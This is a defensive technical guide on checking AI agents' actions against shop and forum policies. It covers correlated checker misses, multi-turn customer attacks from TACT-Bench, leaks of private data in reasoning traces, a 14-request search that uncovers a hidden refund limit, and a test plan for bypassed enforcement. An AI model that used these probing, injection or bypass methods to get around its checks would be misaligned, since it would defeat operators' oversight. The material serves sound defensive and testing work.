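### Rules about the order of steps

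Suppose the shop's policy allows a refund only after someone has inspected the same order. No single tool call breaks this rule on its own, because the violation consists of a missing earlier step. For every refund *e* in the agent's record, the checker has to establish that

refund(*e*) ⇒ there is an earlier *e′* with inspection(*e′*) and order(*e′*) = order(*e*).

The last part matters because an agent could otherwise inspect one kettle and refund another.

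*VIGIL*, a preprint by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes a system of the same name that checks rules of this form. The system converts an agent's tool calls into a uniform list of events. A language model translates the written policy into formulas about those events, and a solver checks each formula before the next call runs. If a formula fails, the solver identifies the call responsible.

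The researchers tested it on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a written rule. They compared it with Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge of the whole run, and with two earlier systems, Progent and AgentSpec, that decide one call at a time:

| Checker | Violating runs missed, of 72 | Harmless runs flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 3 | 8 |
| Language-model judge | 24 | 5 |
| Progent | 32 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 38 | 12 |

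VIGIL had almost no advantage over the language-model judge on AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the violation. VIGIL caught 298 violating runs with 35 false alarms, and the judge caught 297 with 34. An operator whose policy has no rules about order or earlier steps would gain little from VIGIL.

VIGIL's false alarms came from translation errors. One policy restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the language model left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single appointment. Dropping a qualifier makes a prohibition too strict, but it makes an exception too broad, which causes misses. If the shop waives inspections for broken goods worth less than 20 euros, a translation without "broken" would waive them for all goods under 20 euros.

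The misses came from steps that VIGIL couldn't observe. In one run, an agent started a script that packed a file into an unencrypted archive and deleted the original without the required check in between. Both steps happened inside the script, so the record contained only one harmless-looking call, and a better translation wouldn't have helped.

Checking each run took 4.38 seconds on average, of which translation took 4.05 and the solver 0.27. Li and colleagues suggest translating each policy once and storing the result, which would remove most of the delay. A person could also read the stored formulas before use and notice errors such as a missing "bulk" or a "≥" that should be "=".

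### Two checkers that miss the same things

If one checker misses 10 percent of violations, adding a second that also misses 10 percent seems to reduce the rate to 1 percent. This is true only if their misses are independent. Let *p* be the miss rate of each checker and *r* the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if both always miss the same items. The chance that both miss a violation is

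*P*(both miss) = *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*).

The term *p*² is the result for independent checkers, and *rp*(1 − *p*) is the extra risk from shared weaknesses. For *p* = 10 percent:

| Correlation *r* | Both miss | Of 1,000 violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 82 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100 |

At *r* = 0.5, the second checker catches 90 percent of all violations but only 45 percent of those the first checker missed.

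An operator can estimate *r* from a set of known violations. Suppose two checkers each miss 20 of 200 violations. If they were independent, they would share about two of those misses. If they share 11, their joint miss rate is 5.5 percent and *r* is 0.5. An attacker who searches for wording that passes both checkers can push the joint miss rate above this estimate.

In the door-lock test, Mistral and Llama, used as separate checkers, both accepted every value with the wrong capitalization and every reading that was one or two seconds too old. Using them in sequence would have stopped none of those requests, so two models from different companies can share a weakness. Asking the same judges twice helps even less, since Fujiyama and Shamim's panel almost always repeated its verdicts.

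Solko-Breslin and colleagues warn that standard methods, which assume independence, can severely underestimate the risk when an agent uses several tools in a row. Their calculation uses the correlation if it is known and otherwise assumes the worst case. In the worst case, two checkers that each miss 10 percent of violations miss the same 10 percent, so the second checker adds nothing.

The table also assumes that the operator treats an item as a violation if either checker flags it, which increases false alarms. If each checker wrongly flags 1 percent of permitted posts, the two together wrongly flag nearly 2 percent when their errors are independent, and about 1.5 percent when the correlation between their errors is 0.5.

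The two-stage systems on large platforms catch a violation only if both the fast classifier and the slow model flag it, so the second stage reduces false alarms but adds misses. If each stage has a 10 percent miss rate, the platform misses 19 percent of violations when the errors are independent and 14.5 percent when their correlation, *r*, is 0.5. The fast classifier therefore needs a low threshold, even if that sends many harmless posts to the slow model.

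### What extra reasoning buys

Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *ADAGUARD*, a preprint from the bank Capital One, trained a small checker that can reason about every rule in a policy, about none, or only about those it considers difficult. They measured the average F1 score on several public safety tests and a test of their own with unfamiliar policies:

| Checker | Reasoning | F1 | Seconds per item |
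|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard | None | 89.3% | 2.64 |
| AdaGuard | Every rule | 89.7% | 11.55 |
| AdaGuard | Difficult rules only | 90.3% | 7.45 |
| DynaGuard-8B | None | 83.3% | 2.34 |
| DynaGuard-8B | Yes | 83.9% | 6.73 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Low | 90.5% | 8.12 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Medium | 90.0% | 22.12 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | High | 82.0% | 62.97 |

Reasoning about every rule made AdaGuard more than four times slower for a gain of 0.4 points. Selective reasoning gained one point and took less time. OpenAI's open checker lost 8.5 points going from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting and took almost eight times as long.

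Reasoning helps mostly in difficult cases, which Kazemi Rad and colleagues identified by how often three other models disagreed about the right verdict. It raised the F1 of earlier training versions of AdaGuard by seven to nine points on those cases and made little difference on easy ones.

Reasoning can also make a correct verdict wrong. To teach the model when to reason, the researchers compared its verdicts with and without reasoning during training, and penalised it most heavily when reasoning had introduced an error. Near the end of training, reasoning still turned a right verdict into a wrong one in about 17 percent of the cases where the model used it, and corrected a wrong verdict in about 23 percent.

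F1 doesn't show how much of the gain came from fewer misses, and the researchers generated their policy test by the same process as the training data. In the door-lock test, which gives miss rates directly, a reasoning step reduced Gemma's misses from 4.2 to 2.5 percent and its false alarms from 40 percent to 0. Qwen's misses fell from 7.5 to 4.2 percent. Both models had to compare seven exact conditions, which is easy to get wrong in a hasty reading.

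If one server checked a million forum posts one after another at AdaGuard's speeds, it would need 733 hours without reasoning, 2,069 with selective reasoning and 3,208 with reasoning about every rule. The shop handles far fewer refunds, and a customer won't notice the extra nine seconds that reasoning about every rule adds to a check.

### A customer who keeps asking

A customer who is refused can change their story and keep asking. The preprint *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated shop with a written policy and 33 tools. A language model plays a customer who wants something the policy forbids, such as a refund on a new gift card sent to an unapproved address. The customer can't see the policy and adapts to each refusal. After running out of arguments, the customer asks for something the policy permits, such as a refund to a gift card already on the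 account.

The agent fails if it takes a forbidden action or doesn't reach the permitted outcome. The researchers tested six agents with two guards. Policy-Guard is a language model that reads the whole conversation, the policy and a handwritten checklist for the tool that the agent wants to use. Tool-Guard applies fixed checks to the proposed call, the shop's database and earlier tool results, without using a language model. The averages were:

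| Guard | Failures | Refusals, weighted by success on legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 54.7% |
| Policy-Guard | 29.9% | 56.8% |
| Tool-Guard | 30.9% | 63.3% |

The checklist-based guard reduced failures by about nine points, but almost a third of the attacks still succeeded by this measure. Its lead over the fixed checks was fewer than two of the 153 attacks on each agent. In the last column, an agent gets credit for refusing an attack only to the extent that it can also complete matching legitimate requests. The fixed checks scored clearly better there.

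Some of these failures are wrongful refusals rather than misses. An agent that refuses the forbidden gift card fails if it also refuses the permitted refund, so the 30.9 percent for Tool-Guard doesn't contradict the zero for the typed rule in the smart home. Both guards do have known gaps. Tool-Guard can't detect a violation that is evident only in the conversation, and Policy-Guard fails open if its language model returns an error.

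When the customer first completed an unrelated, legitimate task in the same conversation, the agents' failure rate without a guard rose from 39.3 to 56.3 percent. Sending two of the agents the full policy again just before the attack didn't help. Hashemi Rad and colleagues report guard results only for conversations without this first task, so they don't establish how well a checklist works after one.

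In the simulated shop, a new gift card requires an approval with the same details on the account, so the payment tool could check that the amount and address match the approval exactly and ignore the conversation.

### The cost of human review

Having people review flagged items removes false alarms, which makes it practical to use a more sensitive checker, but review doesn't reduce misses by itself. In the example of a million posts, moderators see the 10,940 that the checker flagged but not the 50 violations it allowed.

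At two minutes per post, reviewing 10,940 posts takes about 365 hours a month, or more than two full-time jobs. Only 950 of the posts are violations, so reviewers spend 23 minutes for each violation they find. With the lower threshold from the same example, the checker would catch 40 more violations and flag 40,000 more posts. Reviewing those extra posts would take another 1,333 hours, or 33 hours for each additional violation.

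A slow language model could read the flagged posts before the moderators do. Suppose it clears 80 percent of the false alarms but also wrongly clears 5 percent of the violations. The moderators' queue shrinks to about 2,900 posts and 97 hours, but misses rise from 50 to about 98, because the model clears 48 violations that a moderator would have seen. One server running at AdaGuard's speed with selective reasoning would need less than 23 hours to read the 10,940 flagged posts.

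These figures assume that moderators make no mistakes and that two minutes are enough. A doubtful post about a specialist subject may take much longer.

### Refunds and forum posts

A refund arrives as structured data, so the shop should rely on exact checks before the payment. Forum posts consist of free text and arrive in large numbers. The same remedy can therefore be a good choice for one and a poor choice for the other:

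| Remedy | Refunds and other actions | Posts and other content |
|---|---|---|
| Typed rule | Amounts, cards, dates and approvals | Countable limits, such as links per post |
| Formal checking | Required order of steps, once a person has checked the translation | Little use where the dispute is about meaning |
| Second checker | A rule and a language model, which fail for different reasons | A different kind of model, tested for shared misses |
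| Extra reasoning | Affordable for every unclear complaint | Only for borderline posts |
| Human review | Before payment, for large or unclear refunds | Before publication for serious threats, afterwards for most other posts |

The customer's complaint is content that leads to an action. The shop can let a language model read it, but should limit what the model's verdict can change. If the model can change the rule engine's "allow" to "escalate" but not the reverse, its mistakes can delay a valid refund but can't cause the approval of one that the rules forbid.

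## What can a verdict's reasons give away, and to whom?

A correct verdict can still do harm through its explanation. Suppose a customer, Ms Berger, asks the shop to refund 140 euros to a card that didn't pay for her order. The checker rightly escalates the request, and the language model that read her complaint writes four sentences in the reasoning field:

| Sentence | Kind of information | Possible harm |
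|---|---|---|
| "The customer was in hospital when the kettle arrived." | Personal data copied from the complaint | Employees and outside companies learn about her health |
| "The card ending in 4471 belongs to Paul Lang, who has two fraud warnings." | Facts about someone else that the checker looked up | She learns a stranger's name and history |
| "140 euros is above the automatic limit of 100." | An internal rule | Fraudsters learn to claim 95 euros |
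| "The photo looked genuine at first but scored 0.62 for editing, just over the cut-off of 0.60." | The model's working | A forger learns that a slightly better photo would pass |

If an agent's request contains a password or an access key, the model can copy that into its explanation too.

Structured reasons can also leak information. Gazitt and colleagues give an example of a denial that lists a network address, a time and an operating system as conditions that failed the policy. In another of their examples, one denial has the reason "resource not found" and the next has "Subject is a viewer of the resource". Anyone who receives such reasons can work out which documents exist. The shop should give the same reason for "no such order" and "another customer's order", because otherwise a stranger could find valid order numbers.

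### Where the explanation goes

The support agent needs some explanation to answer the customer, but it may repeat anything it has read, even if its instructions forbid this. The preprint *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) tested 12 open models in simulated services such as a patient portal and a tax office. Each model received invented records of three people and a rule against giving one person's data to another. The larger version of Apertus, a Swiss model, disclosed protected data in 4 percent of cases when users asked outright for someone else's social security number and diagnosis, and in 95 percent when the request was presented as correcting a wrong entry.

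A stricter rule reduced that rate only to 88 percent for Apertus, but from 66 to 21 percent for Qwen3 32B. Google's Gemma 4 disclosed almost nothing under either rule. The shop can't know how its agent will respond to an untried request, so it should give the agent only what the customer may read.

The enforcement point or the decision point also writes the explanation to a log, and engineers often copy logs to a monitoring service to find faults. The preprint *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (Das, Chintha and colleagues, 2026) lists logs, developer dashboards and analytics systems as places where a model's reasoning accumulates even if users never see it. If another company runs the monitoring service, the shop has sent that company information about Ms Berger's hospital stay.

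Developers may use logged verdicts to train the next checker. A model can memorise rare details from its training data and reproduce them, and deleting the log entry doesn't remove them from the model.

### Finding a hidden limit in 14 answers

A fraudster can find the limit even when verdicts omit their reasons. Suppose the fraudster knows only that the limit is a whole number of euros between 1 and 10,000. A reason that states the limit reveals it in one answer. Without a reason, the fraudster can keep requesting an amount near the middle of the remaining range, and each "allow" or "escalate" rules out about half of it. Because *n* such answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ values, 13 answers (8,192 values) may not be enough, but 14 (16,384 values) always are.

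With the shop's limit of 100 euros, the search would go like this:

| Requests | Amounts in euros | Verdict | Possible limits afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 5,001; 2,501; 1,251; 626; 314; 158 | escalate | 1 to 157 |
| 7 | 80 | allow | 80 to 157 |
| 8 | 119 | escalate | 80 to 118 |
| 9 | 100 | allow | 100 to 118 |
| 10–14 | 110; 105; 103; 102; 101 | escalate | 100 |

Setting the limit to an exact number of cents would hardly help, because finding one value among a million takes only 20 yes-or-no answers. Reason codes can speed up the search. If they distinguished amounts slightly over the limit from amounts far over it, with four possible answers in all, seven answers could be enough.

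In the shop, two of the requests in this search lead to real payments, and 12 end up in a manager's queue. If the rule engine rejects claims for more than the price of the order, the fraudster needs an order worth more than 5,000 euros to make the first request.

Probing is much easier if someone can query the decision point without carrying out the action. Gazitt and colleagues let a caller put many requests in one message. A message with 99 well-chosen amounts narrows 10,000 possible limits to 100, and a second message with 99 more identifies the exact one. A rate limit therefore has to count requests rather than messages.

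Rate limits only delay the search, because at three requests a day, 14 answers take five days. Here too, the cap of three refusals per order is stronger than a rate limit, because an attacker who halves the range with each answer still has 1,250 possible values left after three answers.

The shop can also look for probing. Honest customers rarely claim many different amounts for one kettle, and even more rarely claim amounts that close in on a single number. Once software detects this pattern, it can escalate every further request from that account, whatever the amount, so that the answers carry no information about the limit. An attacker who spreads the requests over many accounts and several weeks may still look like a group of ordinary customers.

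The shop should therefore assume that fraudsters will learn the limit, and not rely on its secrecy for protection. Once they know it, they can claim 95 euros at a time, but the daily budget still stops them.

### Refusals that disclose a diagnosis

Short answers can also disclose facts about people. In Otroshi Shahreza's tests, both versions of Apertus correctly answered 93 percent of yes/no questions about another person's diagnosis. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.3 70B mostly resisted the requests for corrections, but when they answered whether the other person was older than the user, they were right 96 and 81 percent of the time, respectively. A filter that searches for names and numbers would find nothing in a one-word answer.

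Even refusing to answer can disclose the answer. With its reasoning switched on, Qwen3 32B refused to say whether someone had a mental-health diagnosis for 75 percent of the people who had one and 25 percent of those who didn't. Most people without a diagnosis got a plain "no". If one person in ten has such a diagnosis, a refusal raises the probability to

(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.25) = 25 percent.

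The refusal leaks information because the model looked up the diagnosis before deciding whether to refuse. If a fixed rule refused the question for everyone before the model read the record, the refusal would reveal nothing.

The shop can make the same mistake with customer messages. If it sends "We need to look at your account" only to customers with fraud warnings, they'll soon understand what it means. Sending the same message for every escalated refund avoids this.

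### Private data in reasoning traces

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This trace is usually much longer than the explanation in a verdict, and operators often assume that outsiders will not see it.

Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, examined what models' reasoning traces contain. They gave models the profiles of 20 invented people, each with 26 items such as age and health conditions. In eight situations, such as booking a restaurant or a medical appointment, the model had to decide whether to share a particular item, for 4,160 questions in all. They instructed the model to use placeholders instead of the real values in its reasoning.

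The eight reasoning models in this test mostly ignored that instruction. Between 19 and 78 percent of their traces contained private data, while at most about 5 percent contained a placeholder. The researchers examined 100 leaking traces by hand and found that three quarters of the leaks were simple recall, as when a model that had to decide whether to share someone's age began by writing down the age.

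On average, 5.6 percent of answers also contained part of the reasoning trace, and for one model 26.4 percent did. Green and colleagues then tried to extract the reasoning with a prompt injection. In 24.7 percent of cases, this revealed at least one private item that a similar attack on the model's instructions had not.

When the researchers raised the reasoning length from 175 to 1,050 tokens (word fragments) in three models, the share of answers without a leak rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share of reasoning traces with private data also rose, by about 12 points. An operator who measures only the answers would miss the leaks in the traces and conclude that extra reasoning protects privacy.

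Newer models have the same problem to very different degrees. Otroshi Shahreza sent eight models with reasoning switched on 630 requests for other people's records, some direct and some indirect. Among replies whose reasoning was complete, the leaks were distributed as follows:

| Model | Leak in the answer | Leak only in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 79% | 7% |
| Apertus 70B | 51% | 20% |
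| Qwen3 8B | 42% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 27% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 75% | 13% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 0% | 49% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0% | 16% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 3% |

Someone who reads only Olmo 3.1's answers would see no leaks. The smaller Olmo model reproduced protected records in up to 32 percent of replies even when the question had nothing to do with anyone's data, so a checker's trace may contain more information than the case requires.

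All the records were synthetic, and the models ran without access controls or filters. The rates describe how a model behaves when a confidentiality instruction is its only protection, and a service with those other protections may do better.

*Safer Reasoning Traces*, a 2026 preprint by Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, compared plain requests with requests for step-by-step reasoning across six models and 11 types of personal data, with 100 tests for each combination. The average leak rate rose from 52.3 percent with plain requests to 86.3 percent with reasoning requests. But the reasoning requests also required a structured list of steps, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of reasoning alone. OpenAI's o3 leaked least under both conditions, at 16.8 and 63.7 percent.

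Conversations between agents show a less consistent pattern. In *Loose Lips*, a 2026 preprint, the reasoning versions of Qwen models generally leaked more than the plain versions. But both small 4-billion-parameter versions were among the worst leakers, so the reasoning mode can't be the only cause. Models that completed more of their task tended to leak more, which suggests that helpfulness also contributes.

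### Can a model keep its reasoning clean?

Asking the model to leave personal data out of its reasoning is easy but unreliable. In Otroshi Shahreza's tests, the instruction didn't significantly reduce hidden leaks in any model, and in the smaller Olmo model they rose from 13 to 17 percent.

Das and colleagues report better results from a longer instruction that lists the kinds of data to avoid, and from training models on 350 examples with clean reasoning. Both methods reduced leaks substantially with little loss of usefulness. The instruction worked best for the strongest models, while weaker ones needed the training. The two studies used different models, wording and tests, so either result may not hold for a particular checker.

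Das and colleagues also show how the leak arises in gpt-oss-20b, the model from which OpenAI built its smaller open checker. A user asked for a company announcement without the employee's name, number or email address. The model listed all three in its reasoning as a reminder of what to leave out. A checker that looks for personal data in forum posts has a very similar task.

Green and colleagues removed the private data from the trace before the model wrote its answer. Privacy improved by about 3 percentage points on average, but usefulness fell by about 8. For a verdict, it's usually better to delete the trace after the model has issued the verdict. Deleting it then can't change the verdict, but engineers lose material that might have explained an error.

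A second model that inspects the explanation for leaks can itself leak. While developing such an inspector, Ahrend and colleagues found it tended to repeat its instructions and write long replies. They switched to a short prompt that forbade repetition and required a fixed output format, and the inspector then returned only its assessment. The shop's checker should likewise return a few fixed fields and no other text.

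### A separate reason for each reader

Reason codes prevent many leaks because a program chooses them from a fixed list. The code card_mismatch can't contain Paul Lang's name, however the model phrased its reasoning. The codes still need careful naming, since one such as card_has_fraud_warning discloses a fact about him.

Different readers need different amounts of detail. For Ms Berger's refund, the shop could replace the four leaking sentences with these versions:

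| Reader | Version |
|---|---|
| Customer | "A colleague will check your refund and reply within two working days. If you would prefer the money on the card you paid with, please tell us." |
| Support agent | The code needs_review and permission to send the customer's message |
| Employee who decides | "Above the automatic limit. Different card. Photo needs a closer look." A link opens the case file. |
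| Evidence record | over_limit, card_mismatch, image_check, the case number and the policy digest |
| Monitoring service | The number of escalations per hour for each code |
| Training data | Nothing by default; after review, an invented complaint of the same kind with the correct verdict |

The employee's version leaves out Paul Lang's name because the mismatch is enough to start the review. An employee who needs to know whose card it is can open the record, and the shop can log that access.

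Gazitt and colleagues put separate reasons for administrators and users in the same response. If a web page forwards the whole response to the user's browser, the user can read the administrator's reason even if the page doesn't display it. The decision point can avoid this by sending the detailed reason only to the restricted case file and returning a case number.

The Agent Policy Specification allows the reason for a security-sensitive denial to be omitted, which protects the details. But if ordinary denials have reasons and fraud-related ones don't, the missing reason reveals which denials are fraud-related. The response may also contain the name of the policy that produced it. In the specification's example, that name is "no-ssn", which discloses that the system looks for US social security numbers. An operator who omits the reason should therefore omit or disguise the policy name too,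 and treat a whole class of denials the same way.

### Redaction before the log is written

An append-only log makes it awkward to remove personal data later, because deleting a name from an old entry breaks the hash chain. The shop should therefore redact each entry before writing it:

1. The program replaces the model's explanation with reason codes.
2. It stores the complaint in a separate, restricted database under a case number.
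3. It computes a digest of the complaint together with a random value, called a salt, and stores the salt with the complaint.
4. It writes the codes, the case number and the digest to the log.

When the retention period ends, the shop deletes the complaint and the salt. The log's chain stays intact, and the remaining digest reveals nothing useful. If the shop had computed the digest without a salt, someone could guess short texts, such as a date of birth, compute the digest of each guess and look for a match.

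Saving a redacted version of the free text is riskier because software has to find all the personal data in it. The simplest detector that Ahrend and colleagues tested looks for patterns such as the "@" in an email address or a long row of digits. It has no pattern for names or job titles, which belong to the group of data that the models leaked most often, in 98.3 percent of the step-by-step tests. They also tested a language model and a trained classifier, a program that recognises names and similar entities, but no method was best for all models. Even a detector that finds every name could leave a health detail such as "was in hospital when the kettle arrived" next to the case number.

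*The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, has agents declare a goal and their reasoning before each action. The draft bars personal data from the goal and recommends an automatic check before the declaration enters the log. Checking first matters because the log stores the complete declaration in a signed entry, and any later correction would break the signature.

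Redaction makes audits harder. An auditor who wants to rerun Ms Berger's request needs the original complaint, so the shop has to keep it somewhere for a while. If only the employees who handle disputes can open the database, fewer people could misuse it, but Das and colleagues rightly count insiders with legitimate access to the logs among the possible attackers. After the shop deletes the complaint, an auditor can still verify that the log is intact but can no longer check whether the verdict was right.

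The retention period should depend on how long people can dispute a verdict. The shop might keep complaints until the payment dispute period ends, and the codes for several years. Copies in backups, monitoring services and training sets need the same deletion date, or deleting the original achieves little.

### Proofs that keep the policy private

Some operators want to prove that they applied a policy without showing it to anyone. Fatonie and colleagues propose to do this with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In their draft standard for Ethereum, ERC-8354, the process works as follows:

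1. The policy's owner publishes a digest of the policy in a registry.
2. For each proposed action, the owner's software applies the secret policy and computes the verdict.
3. It produces a proof that the policy matches the published digest and leads to this verdict for this action.
4. A program on the blockchain checks the proof, along with the permitted recipient, the expiry and whether someone has already used the verdict. Only then does the action run.

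The method hides the policy but not the action, which is public once it runs on the blockchain. Denied actions normally stay private because nobody submits them.

A digest doesn't hide a policy that people can guess. If a fraudster knew the wording of the shop's policy except for the limit, they could compute 10,000 digests, one for each possible limit, and compare them with the published one. This would reveal the limit without making a refund request. Fatonie and colleagues therefore require the owners of easily guessed policies to add a salt.

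The draft goes too far in promising that no observer, including the agent that carries out the action, learns the rules that permitted it. The proof reveals nothing beyond the verdict, but each verdict can be used as an answer in a search, and 14 verdicts are still enough to find the shop's limit. The draft also separates refusals into three kinds: a rule forbade the action, no rule authorised it, or the software couldn't evaluate the policy. This distinction helps an honest agent decide what to do next but also gives an attacker more information per answer.

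Secrecy also disadvantages honest users. Fatonie and colleagues acknowledge that a refused agent can't tell whether a harsh rule was applied correctly or a fair one was applied incorrectly. They describe a policy owner who will show the rules to nobody as "an unaccountable oracle with extra steps". They propose showing the policy to an auditor, who computes its digest and compares it with the registry.

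The shop gains little from such a proof because it runs both the decision point and the enforcement point. The method makes more sense when one company writes the policy and another company, which doesn't trust the first, has to rely on the verdicts.

### The duty to explain in EU law

People can't contest a decision if they don't know the reasons for it. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act therefore requires hosting services to give users a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when they restrict content or accounts because the content is illegal or breaks their terms. The article covers the forum's decision to remove a post, but not the shop's decision about a refund.

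The statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automated means, the legal or contractual ground and the ways to contest the decision. It must be as precise as reasonably possible in the circumstances, so a bare code such as rule_4 would hardly be enough. The service may identify the person who reported the content only when strictly necessary.

Article 24(5) adds a public audience. Online platforms, except micro and small enterprises, must also send their statements to a database run by the European Commission, and must make sure that the entries contain no personal data. The forum therefore needs two versions:

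| Part | Statement to the author | Entry in the public database |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | "We removed your post of 3 October." | Removal of a post |
| Facts | "It linked to a program that aims automatically in ranked matches." | Link to cheating software |
| Ground | "Rule 4 forbids sharing such programs because they spoil the game for others." | The forum's terms, rule 4, with the same explanation |
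| Automation | "Software found the post, and a moderator made the decision." | Automated detection, human decision |

The public entry shouldn't quote the post, even without the author's name, because readers could find the author by searching for the quotation.

Article 17 doesn't list scores or thresholds among the required details, so the forum can usually explain which conduct broke which rule without revealing how its classifier found the post. The article also exempts deceptive commercial content spread in large volumes, so a platform doesn't have to give spammers reasons that could help them evade detection. For most other removals, the forum can't leave out the reason because it considers the denial sensitive.

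The forum also should not send out the checker's own explanation without reading it first, because the checker may have invented the reason, and an author who appeals against an invented reason is contesting the wrong thing.

The law also affects how long the forum keeps its records. Article 20 of the same act requires platforms larger than a small enterprise to accept complaints for at least six months after a decision. If the forum deletes the post and the detailed reasons after 30 days, it can't properly review a complaint made in the fifth month.

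### What to tell a refused agent

An agent told only "deny" may try the same thing again. Sato argues that such retries waste computing power, and requires every denial to include a reason, a copy of the agent's declaration and the fields that would have to change for the action to be allowed. The draft also recommends listing the actions currently available. Palumbo and colleagues provide some evidence for this approach, as their agents completed more airline tasks when the monitor explained why it had blocked an action.

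Sato's draft also shows how easily a helpful denial can reveal too much. Its security section forbids guidance that reveals policy thresholds, but its example of good guidance tells the agent that the next attempt needs a confidence level of "0.75 or above". The agent reports that level itself, so a compromised agent can enter 0.75. The draft partly compensates by forbidding policies that grant extra rights based on this number alone, and by flagging agents whose confident requests often fail. After a set number of refusals, the case goes to a person.

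The denial also contains a copy of the declaration, so it repeats any personal data the agent included there. Any program that logs the response then stores that data again.

Whether a hint is safe depends on what someone has to do to satisfy it. The shop can tell everyone that refunds to the card used for the purchase are easier to approve, because a fraudster gains nothing by sending money back to the buyer. Gazitt and colleagues give an example in which a denied user is told to sign in again with a hardware key, and knowing this doesn't help a thief who lacks the key. But anyone can act on "claim less than 100 euros" or "use a photo that scores below 0.60".

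Fujiyama and Shamim drew the same distinction between evidence an attacker can write and evidence an attacker can't. The shop can explain the condition openly when the decisive fact comes from the payment provider's record or an inspection of the kettle. In Mellafe Zuvic's small test, the attacking model did not get past exact rules even though it saw the reason for every denial.

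## How can an operator test whether the defences work?

The shop can test for forged verdicts, bypassed checks and leaked data by trying to cause each failure. Missed violations are harder to test for, because nobody knows which allowed refunds were wrong.

The operator should run most of these tests in a copy of the system with its own keys and a test account at the payment provider. Tests on a copy won't find a forgotten key or an old script in the live system, so the operator also needs to search for bypasses there, using real one-cent refunds to a card that the shop owns.

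### Tampering with test verdicts

The tester begins with a genuine permit for a 40-euro refund and presents it unchanged. This payment has to succeed, because a payment service that refused everything due to a fault would otherwise pass all the other tests. Each further test uses a fresh verdict and changes one thing:

| Change | Expected result |
|---|---|
| "Escalate" becomes "allow" on a 400-euro refund, with the old signature | Refused: invalid signature |
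| The same change, signed with the tester's own key, with the public key enclosed | Refused: unknown key |
| The permit stays the same, but the order rises from 40 to 400 euros | Refused: digest doesn't match |
| Another enforcement point presents the permit | Refused: wrong recipient |
| The tester presents the permit a minute after it expires | Refused: expired |
| The tester presents the permit again after a successful refund | Refused: already used |
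| A manager lowers the limit before the tester presents the permit | Refused: policy has changed |

The tester should check the reason for each refusal. If the altered verdict had also expired, it could be refused even if the signature check did not work. Schrock recommends that enforcement points give different reasons for a policy denial and for a refusal caused by a fault, which makes it easier to spot a refusal with a different cause from the one being tested.

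Replay needs two more tests. Schrock considers an in-memory list of used permits insufficient for production, so the tester should use a permit, restart the payment service and present the permit again. The tester should also send many copies of another permit at the same moment. Each permit should produce exactly one payment.

To confirm that no payment was made, the operator has to check the payment provider's statement. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* explains that the audit log in Microsoft's toolkit records what an agent attempted and whether the rules allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded.

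The rules and the log need tests too. The tester tries to raise the limit using the agent's credential, and the system should refuse. The tester then changes one entry in a copy of the log and runs the verification program. After restoring that entry, the tester deletes the last entry and runs the program again. The program should report a problem both times, but it can detect the deletion only if it has a checkpoint from outside the log.

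### Trying every route to the money

An inventory of routes should start from the effect, which here is moving money. The shop lists every credential that can do this, then every program and person able to use each one. The list might include the payment tool, the parcel-tracking web client, a nightly script that retries failed refunds, a staff page and the provider's own website. Comparing the list with a month of the provider's statements can reveal a forgotten route if a refund was made with an unlisted credential.

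The tester then tries to refund one cent without a permit on each route, putting a different marker in each payment reference, such as TEST-03 for the nightly script. None of the markers should appear on the provider's statement. If one does, it identifies the open route, even if a background job sent the money hours later. If managers need a manual route for emergencies, the shop should record it as an exception and review every refund made that way.

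The strength of a defence also depends on which component refuses the action. Schrock defines three classes of enforcement and requires each enforcement point to declare its class without overstating it. In the strongest class, the system that performs the action refuses to act without a valid decision. In the middle class, a layer between the agent and the credential checks the action, so anyone who controls that layer's code can bypass the check. In the weakest class, actions run independently and the software only collects evidence. If the provider accepts a refund order sent directly with the shop's payment key, the shop's enforcement is in the middle class at best.

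Switching off the decision point tests only one kind of outage. The tester should also block the network, delay the answer beyond the timeout, return an invented verdict such as "maybe" and leave out a required field. The enforcement point should withhold the refund each time. The tester should also crash the classifier behind the decision point, since some systems fail open there. After reconnecting everything, the tester should confirm that waiting refunds get a new verdict before they go out.

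### Planting fake secrets

To test for leaks, the shop puts invented private data into every place the checker reads, with a different value in each:

| Place | Fake secret |
|---|---|
| Complaint | A stay at the invented "Clinic Orvanta" |
| Another customer's record | The name "Paul Tervolin" and a test card number |
| The model's instructions | An access key that opens nothing |
| Photo-checking tool's result | A score of 0.61847 |

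The tester submits the refund request and searches for all these values in the customer's message, the decision point's response, the evidence record, the monitoring service, error reports and training data. Because each value is unique, a match shows which source leaked. The clinic's name should appear in the restricted complaint database and nowhere else. If the search doesn't find it there, the search is broken.

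The tester should pay particular attention to requests that cause errors, because a crash report may contain the whole request and skip the usual redaction. Saha forbids redacting existing log entries, so the tester should search the log immediately after the request and search the backups again after the retention period ends.

An exact search misses a paraphrase such as "the customer was ill", a translation, or the last four digits of a card. It also misses refusals that reveal information. A paired test can find some of these leaks. The shop creates two customers who are identical except that one has a fraud warning, sends the same request for both, and compares the messages, reason codes and response times. A language model's wording can vary even between identical requests, so the tester has to repeat each pair many times and look for a consistent difference.

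### Fifty misses among 989,060 posts

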